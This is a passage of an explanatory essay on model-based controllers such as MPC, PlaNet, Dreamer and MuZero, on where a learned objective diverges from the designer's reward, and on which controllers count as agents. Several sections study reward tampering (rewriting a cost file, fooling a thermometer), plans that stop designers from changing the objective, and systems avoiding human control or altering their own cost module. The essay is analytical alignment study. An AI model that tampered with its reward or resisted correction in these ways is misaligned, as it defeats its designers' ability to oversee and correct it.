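This defence works only while the true reward keeps arriving. After training ends, nothing in PlaNet compares the head's output with a reward, so an error in the head affects the choice of action just as a wrong term in a cost function would. A scorer trained on human preferences has no incoming reward to correct it, even during use. A good training target is not enough either. In the drawer task of Bakshi and Bose, the human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the clear pairs, and hard search still failed.

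A formula also differs in kind from a network that predicts its output. The formula assigns a cost to a temperature, while the reward head predicts the reward that will arrive, so even a perfect head's prediction can differ from what the formula assigns.

### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose the heating controller has a third action, "edit", which leaves the heater off and rewrites the cost file so that every later cost is 0.

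A planner that applies its present formula to the predicted temperatures gains nothing from this action. From 19 °C, the best plan that starts with "edit" takes the room to 18 and then 20 °C, at a cost of 12, while "on, off" has a cost of 3. A planner that predicts the cost file's future output predicts a cost of 0 for editing, so it chooses to edit.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) analyses this difference. One of its remedies is to score all predicted futures with the current reward function, as hand-written MPC and PETS already do. PlaNet does not, because its reward head learns from the rewards it receives. If an episode in which the reward was edited gets into the recordings, and the latent state keeps track of the edit, ordinary regression will train the head to predict high reward from editing. That prediction would be accurate,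 which is perhaps the best reason to place the departure at the reward head.

Scoring plans with the current formula doesn't prevent them from tampering with the formula's inputs. For example, a plan could involve holding a lamp against the thermometer. If the dynamics model predicts thermometer readings, the formula will give that plan a low cost while the room stays cold. Everitt and colleagues treat this kind of tampering as a separate problem, and a hand-written cost doesn't solve it.

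They also point out a side effect that can arise when a planner scores the future with its current function but predicts that its later decisions will follow whatever function is in place by then. A plan to stop the designer from changing the function may then score higher, because a controller with a different function would do worse by the current one. An ordinary MPC plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it does not represent the controller replanning later with a new function.

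### An outdated terminal value

Errors in the dynamics model and the reward head can both be treated as mistaken predictions as long as correcting them restores the designer's ranking. If correcting them is not enough to restore it, there is a case that the pursued objective first departs from the designer's reward in the terminal value.

1. If the score stays wrong after engineers have corrected the predicted states and rewards, the remaining part supplies an objective of its own.
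2. After a change of reward, TD-MPC2's old critic still scores everything beyond the third step, even if the dynamics model and the reward head are both correct.
3. Therefore the pursued objective first departs from the reward at the terminal value.

In the heated-room example, an old terminal cost kept the temperature between 19 and 21 °C after the designer lowered the target to 18 °C, even though the model and the new stage cost were exact.

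Whether the terminal value is the first departure depends on whether the test allows for delay. If the score must follow a new reward immediately, PlaNet already fails, because its reward head needs new data to learn that reward. The terminal value comes first only if the reward head is allowed time to learn before the rest of the score is checked.

The main objection is that an exact value function adds no new aim, since it only sums the designer's reward over the steps that the plan leaves out. On this view, an outdated critic is one more bad prediction, because the returns it predicts correctly are for a reward that no longer applies.

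A value function is exact only for a particular policy, discount and reward. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return the actor would earn from a state, but the planner keeps choosing the actions. Suppose two plans collect equal reward before their final states. From the first plan's final state, the actor would earn 50 and the planner 90. From the second's, the actor would earn 60 and the planner 70. Even if the critic's values for the actor are exact, the planner will choose the second plan, although the first would bring more of the designer's reward.

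Training also ties the critic to the reward less closely than it ties the reward head. The reward head's target is a measured reward. If every step earned the same reward and the discount were 0.99, measured reward would make up only 1% of the critic's target, and the rest would be the critic's own estimate. The defence that the training target is still the designer's reward therefore applies to much less of what the critic learns.

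Retraining the critic on the new reward will eventually remove its old aim, provided the data cover the relevant states. Until then, its preference could be called an aim or an outdated estimate, which is partly a choice of words. Either way, an engineer who has fixed the dynamics and the reward head may wrongly conclude that the repair is complete, even though the critic still reflects the old reward.

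### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an "intrinsic cost" module that engineers write and training can't change. It takes the present state or a predicted one and returns a number for how bad that state is. A separate critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In MPC terms, the stage cost is fixed and the terminal cost is learned. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the system's behaviour can't drift.

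The immutable cost can still be a source of error, although the design appears to remove the reward head's errors and leave only the critic's. The cost module takes in states produced by a trained encoder and world model, so a change in what those states represent can change the cost of the same situation without anyone editing the module.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objects that some of the drives LeCun proposes, such as hunger and curiosity, could give a capable system a reason to secure its own power supply or avoid human control. This could happen even if the system pursued the written cost function perfectly, so the objection concerns the gap between the reward and the designer's intent.

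Byrnes's other objection is directly relevant to the reward head. LeCun suggests that the cost could be low when nearby people are happy, but nobody can write a formula that recognises happiness in camera images. Byrnes supposes that engineers would ask people to rate video frames, train a network on the ratings, and then freeze it inside the cost module, which would make the cost fixed but not hand-written. The network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic would have to extend those scores to plans unlike any the system had tried. A planner searching for low costs would tend to find the errors in both. LeCun's description is brief, so this is one guess at the implementation, and another might work better.

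Freezing a learned reward head stops it from drifting, but also prevents further training from correcting its errors. A head that wrongly rewarded 23 °C would keep doing so as long as it stayed frozen.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests adding a controller to H-JEPA, the hierarchical world model in LeCun's proposal, to adjust the actor when its plans turn out not to be pro-social enough. The reply concedes that this controller could fail too, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter anything, including the supposedly immutable cost module. Scoring plans with the current cost function would remove one motive for such tampering but wouldn't make it physically impossible.

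### Reward as a training signal

All three answers so far treat the designer's reward as a goal that the system might or might not share. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

1. In reinforcement learning, reward acts on a system by changing its weights during training.
2. A signal that changes the weights needn't be represented in the trained system, let alone as a goal.
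3. Therefore one should ask what training has taught the system to do, instead of where its goal departed from the reward.

In one of his examples, a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do so. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it won't necessarily press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek the reward itself.

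Turner points out that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as much as it selects for high reward. If the robot gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. He also notes that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy require far more exploration than any real program could do, and a system that has never pressed the button has never been rewarded for pressing it.

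In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and Reinforce. But the essay itself says that its main lessons probably extend to model-based systems, though the setup will affect what a system comes to pursue.

PETS is a clear exception, because its planner ranks plans by the designer's own reward formula. Reward is literally a goal here, and the formula compares outcomes, which Turner says a reward function does not do.

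PlaNet is nearly as clear a case. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. PlaNet would make that choice whenever its reward head predicted more reward for it, since PlaNet scores plans only by predicted reward. Turner's point about exploration still matters, because the head may never have been trained on data that includes the button. The red object also matters, because if red and the goal always coincide in the recordings, the head may learn to respond to red, and the planner will then search for red objects. For a system that searches, Turner's argument about what accompanies reward implies that the pursued objective first departs from the designer's reward at the reward head.

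Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related criticism in the comments on the essay. He wrote that it would be a huge caveat if the essay's claims didn't apply to policy gradients or to the model-based control that people use in practice. He also expects training to favour a system that picks actions because they lead to reward over one that tries to complete the task, at least if the system understands its situation well and the reward doesn't match the task perfectly.

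Turner suggested that a sufficiently reflective agent might refuse a tempting reward because it foresees how the reward would change its later behaviour. Jacob Cannell replied that a model-based agent would normally take the reward, and bet that EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero, would do so. Neither reported an experiment. MuZero's design supports Cannell, because no node in its search tree represents a change to its own weights, so the search cannot penalise a plan for causing such a change.

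Dreamer fits Turner's account much better. Once trained, its actor chooses actions without predicting rewards. DreamerV3 trains its actor with Reinforce, one of the methods named in the note, though the rewards come from imagined rollouts. The same kind of world model can therefore support a system that searches for reward or one that only used reward in training.

A trained network can also follow reward without a hand-built planner. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever occasionally changes. A network without memory learns to pull the lever that was rewarded in training and keeps pulling it after a change. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn during training to switch levers after a few failures, and it can still do so once its weights are frozen. Dreamer's encoder receives images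 and past actions but not rewards, so its actor could do this only if the rewards could be inferred from the images.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a system running a policy trained by current reinforcement learning doesn't *necessarily* act to maximise the reward function. This version is hard to dispute and no longer conflicts with the other three answers. It is a warning against assuming that the trained system shares the designer's goal, while those answers concern where the two goals diverge in systems that search.

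### A learned objective under a hand-built search

The alignment literature had already distinguished the objective used in training from the one the trained system pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Their main concern is mesa-optimisers, which are optimisers produced by training. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used to train it, and nobody may know where in the network that objective is represented.

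PlaNet meets the definition of an optimiser because it searches through action sequences and its reward head represents the objective. But its planner is not strictly a mesa-optimiser, because Hafner and colleagues wrote the search and gradient descent didn't discover it. The objective that the planner maximises is learned, however.

The worry about mesa-optimisers therefore applies in part, because the learned score can agree with the designer's reward on all the training data and still differ from it elsewhere. But engineers know where the score is. They can feed a state into the reward head, read the output, and replace the head without changing the search. If the search were hidden in an actor's weights, they would first have to find the score it used.

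The term "training objective" needs care with PlaNet, because its world model is trained to predict the designer's reward, among other things, rather than to maximise it. Only the planner chooses actions to maximise the predicted reward.

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of that work, made a similar distinction in *Utility ≠ Reward*. As Turner summarises it, reward optimises a trained agent, but the agent doesn't necessarily optimise for reward. In PlaNet, reward shapes the head during training, and the planner then optimises for the head's output. Chris van Merwijk, another co-author, replied that the 2019 work already contained Turner's basic point and that calling reward an "objective" was a matter of terminology.

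AlphaZero is a useful test of such distinctions because it combines search, exact rules and a learned evaluator. One can argue that the evaluator only stores the results of earlier searches. With enough time, the search would reach finished games, where the rules give the true result, and any learned bias toward capturing pieces would no longer matter. Programs of this type do give up pieces to make a narrow win safer, as one would expect if the reward counts only wins.

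The opposing argument is that nobody can run that search to the end, so in most positions the score still depends on how the evaluator was trained. Both arguments are sound, but only this one describes the program that actually plays, because the other holds in the limit of a complete search.

Unlimited search would lead AlphaZero to optimize the designer's reward, because it searches using the game's actual rules. MuZero's search uses rewards and positions predicted by its own networks, and searching longer only adds more of these predictions. Even with unlimited search, MuZero would therefore find only the best plan according to its networks.

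## Which of these controllers count as agents

In the heated room, a thermostat set to 20.5 °C and a two-step planner turn the heater on at the same temperatures. Whether either is an agent depends on which published definition is used. Some definitions are based only on behaviour, while others are based on the computation that produces the behaviour or on how the behaviour would change in a different world.

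Six controllers are useful test cases: a bang-bang thermostat, MPC with a fixed model, MPC that keeps relearning its model (as PETS does between trials), PlaNet, Dreamer's actor with frozen weights, and MuZero. They don't fall into a simple order, because Dreamer has more learned parts than PlaNet but doesn't plan at run time.

### Predicting a system from its goals

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional system" for a system whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This way of predicting behaviour became known as the intentional stance. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, people adopt the stance because it works. Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object therefore counts as an intentional system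 if assuming that it behaves rationally yields useful predictions.

The thermostat is the first in the series to count as an agent, but only barely. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett considers it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The paper treats it as a borderline case because describing its mechanism ("start heating below the set temperature") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). A falling stone doesn't count as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly.

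The philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*: the goal must unite behaviours that no single mechanical explanation unites. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. The goal of getting food unites these behaviours, while a physiological account would probably find nothing that unites just them. A bang-bang thermostat fails the condition because one mechanical rule covers everything it does.

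Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions, and $M_g$ the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

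The test used a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, it still counted as an agent.

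For the heated room, suppose there are ten possible thermostat thresholds and ten possible target temperatures, equally likely within each group, and that one threshold and one target fit the record. Both averages are then 0.1, so the probability that the controller is an agent is 50%. Suppose instead that the record covers three electricity prices and the controller switches at a different temperature for each. A device description then needs three thresholds, which gives 1,000 combinations, while a single target still fits the whole record if the cost includes the price. The probability of an agent rises to 99%. The fixed-model planner behaves this way if someone enters each new price, so it is the first controller in the series that clearly counts as an agent.

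A thermostat whose owner resets the dial after every price change would get the same 99%, because the calculation uses only the record of behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so a method that considers only what a system actually does may classify it as an agent. They also note that a system with very few possible behaviours has such a short mechanical description that a goal can't shorten it.

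The result also depends on how the observer weights complicated descriptions. Orseau and colleagues found that penalising slow computations, a natural choice, could make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning computation in their agent descriptions. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

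*Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat a given AI system as an agent, instead of debating whether AI systems will be agents. *The Intentional Stance*, a 2014 blog post, suggests that it may be more productive to think of even a chess computer as something designed to simulate a chess player than to take the intentional stance toward it.

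### Search inside a controller

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option in its search space and get feedback on it, and only its final output matters. A control process follows a single path through the world, and each action affects which options remain. Demski presents these as clusters of examples and doesn't define them formally.

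The thermostat and the fixed-model planner are both control processes, but the planner is the first in the series to contain a selection process, because it scores several plans before acting. It is also the first to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Demski thinks this definition leaves out too much, since plants achieve complicated goals without any apparent search. He suspects that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the level of a chess program.

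Selection and control are both kinds of optimisation, but selection is judged by how highly the options it finds score in its model, and control by how well it succeeds in the real environment. One measure can improve while the other gets worse. When DINO-WM searched for longer, its plans' predicted scores kept improving, but the plans succeeded less often.

Demski also doubts his own distinction. He considers defining selection as optimisation where only the end result matters, but natural selection doesn't fit that definition because it acts on organisms as they live. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, in which case a game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis.

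### Systems that settle on a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed along the way. The system includes both the controller and whatever it controls, so Flint doesn't have to say which part is the agent.

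The thermostat and its room together meet Flint's definition. Whether the room starts at 10 °C or 30 °C, it ends up cycling through 20, 22 and 21 °C, and it returns to that cycle if someone opens a window for a while. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, so a system can qualify without having a controller.

Flint therefore grades optimising systems on measures that include robustness, the range of disturbances a system can absorb, and retargetability, whether a tiny physical change, such as turning a thermostat's dial, could give the system a different target. In PlaNet, reversing the sign of the score would make the planner seek low predicted rewards, though its predictions might be poor in the states it then visited. Dreamer's frozen actor computes no score whose sign an engineer could reverse, so giving it a new goal normally takes retraining.

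Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent, and that retargetability doesn't either, since intervening on almost any part changes the outcome. Flint had already rejected the demand that a definition single out one part. A person needs a liver to earn money, but he thinks asking whether the liver does the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

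A critical review published below the essay points out that Flint's optimising system is essentially what mathematicians call an attractor. It mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without that requirement, the definition would class a runaway greenhouse effect as the same kind of risk as a dangerous AI. With it, the first controller in the series to qualify becomes MPC that keeps relearning its model.

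### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% if it tries to go left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left.

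Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means.

1. The experimenter changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse now slips more often than not, it switches sides.
2. The experimenter makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops reacting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
3. The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse stops reacting to the cheese as well, so it had been choosing for the sake of the effects.

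Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and the goals they serve, assuming, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally.

To apply the test to the heated room, suppose an electrician crosses two wires, so that the command "on" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on. At 19 °C the thermostat sends "on", the room cools to 18 °C, and the thermostat keeps sending "on" while the room gets colder. The fixed-model planner does the same. It compares possible futures at every step, but it predicts them with a model in which "on" still heats the room.

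A planner that relearns its model can recover. Suppose it stores one temperature change for each command and updates that number after each observation. After the first "on", it records that "on" cools the room by 1 °C, and it still predicts the same for "off". The cost formula penalizes "on", so the planner sends "off" next. The room warms from 18 to 20 °C, and the updated model is correct again. MPC that keeps relearning its model is therefore the first controller in the series to qualify as an agent on its own.

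Considering the thermostat's designer complicates this verdict. Kenton and colleagues use a similar example, a heater altered so that it cools the room, and observe that a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They reason similarly that in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't. They concede that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

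The fixed-model planner is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as informing it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and phrases it in terms of whether the system would adapt if it were *aware* that its decisions had different effects. If an engineer enters the effects of the crossed wires into the planner's model, the planner will choose correctly. This change could count as telling the planner a fact, much as one would tell a person, or as rebuilding it.

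Either way, the planner's engineer only needs to know what the commands now do, because the planner computes the new policy, while the thermostat's engineer has to work out the policy as well. This seems a good reason to regard the planner as closer to an agent than the thermostat, even though both fail the test when left alone.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables an observer includes. If the observer leaves out the real goal, the procedure labels one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. The number of agents also depends on the level of detail. In a detailed description, a critic and an actor that simply follows the critic's ratings count as two agents, one trying to predict the reward and the other trying to get a high rating. In a coarser description, they count as a single agent trying to get reward.

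### Frozen actors and MuZero without its search

The table shows the results of the four tests for every system in the series. The results in the third column are for a task the system has learned. For MuZero, the target is a won position against an opponent it can beat.

| Controller | A goal predicts its behaviour | With its surroundings, returns to a target | Searches before acting | Adapts unaided to changed effects |
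|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| MPC, fixed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MPC, model still learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PlaNet, still training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PlaNet, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Dreamer's actor, frozen | Yes | Yes | No | Not in general |
| MuZero, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| MuZero, frozen, search off | Yes | Yes | No | Not in general |

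The answers for Dreamer's frozen actor are nearly the same as for the thermostat. The actor can behave as if it were planning, but Dreamer compares possible futures only during training. Demski describes this arrangement when he notes that searching inside a model, such as by training a network in a physics simulator, often produces an effective controller. His guided missile is also similar, since it may use a simple world model to track its target without searching through plans.

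With its search switched off, MuZero still picks moves from its policy network, and Hamrick and colleagues found that this made little difference on most of their tasks. Orseau and colleagues discuss the corresponding case in AlphaGo, an earlier Go program whose policy network plays well without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. By their standard, such a system is still an agent without its search.

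Turning off MuZero's search changes its classification under the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, at least if the policy network hasn't learned a search of its own. It makes very little difference under the test by Kenton and colleagues, because MuZero's frozen model wouldn't reflect a change in the rules with or without the search.

"Not in general" allows exceptions, such as the recurrent network in the lever example, which keeps adapting after its weights are frozen. A heating controller trained on some rooms with correct wiring and others with crossed wires might also detect the crossed wires after a step or two and adjust its commands.

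### Whether learning a part matters

Suppose one engineer derives the room's model from physics and another fits it to logged data, and both arrive at cooling of 1 °C and heating of 3 °C per step. With the same cost formula, the two planners will act identically in every situation. Any of the four tests can distinguish them only if it also takes into account how each planner was made. Even their origins are alike in that each engineer would have written a different model for a different room.

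Continuing to learn can affect whether a controller counts as an agent, and it doesn't have to involve training a network. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent for business software that keeps its world model as a list of written rules. The agent edits a record, looks for changes it didn't make, and adds, refines or retires rules in response. The language model's weights never change. During this stage, the agent adapts when the effects of an edit change. Later it answers questions from the finished rules and can't experiment any more, so it can't discover that a rule has gone out of date.

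A controller doesn't become more of an agent just because its reward head or critic is learned. PETS already has a goal, set by a hand-written reward formula, and it compares futures and updates its model. PlaNet replaces that formula with a learned network, but it gets the same answers as PETS in the table while both are still learning.

### Whether a score of its own makes a system more of an agent

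One might still think that a controller becomes more of an agent when its score differs from the designer's reward. As long as the two agree, an observer can predict the controller's behavior from the designer's goal alone. But the controller that learned a false cost of zero at 23 °C keeps returning to that temperature. The observer can't predict this from the designer's goal and has to attribute a separate goal to the controller.

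The method of Kenton and colleagues offers some support, since it assigns all the decisions to one agent when a human and a robot both make decisions and share exactly the same goal. If their goals differed, it would identify two agents. But Kenton and colleagues consider the single-agent result a mistake, caused by the shared goal violating one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it.

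The case against requiring an agent's goal to differ from its designer's is stronger, and none of the definitions includes that requirement. If an engineer mistypes the target as 12 °C instead of 21, the planner's score differs greatly from the one the engineer meant to write, but the planner searches and adapts exactly as before. Redwood Research, in a post on what it calls the behavioral selection model, points out that AIs with quite different motivations can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A system that pursues the designer's reward and one that pursues something else could therefore do equally well in training, and the difference in their goals would not make either more of an agent.

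If a learned score has erratic errors, there may be no simple goal that describes which plans it ranks highest. A goal would then be less useful for predicting what the system does, and the system would look more like a device under the calculation by Orseau and colleagues.

Scoring plans with a learned substitute for real outcomes doesn't make a system less of an agent either. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to reward recommender systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, to stop the systems from manipulating people. If engineers fitted that model to past users, a change in how recommendations influence people would change the predicted clicks and therefore the system's policy. The system would still adapt to how it can influence people, even though it is scored only on predicted clicks.
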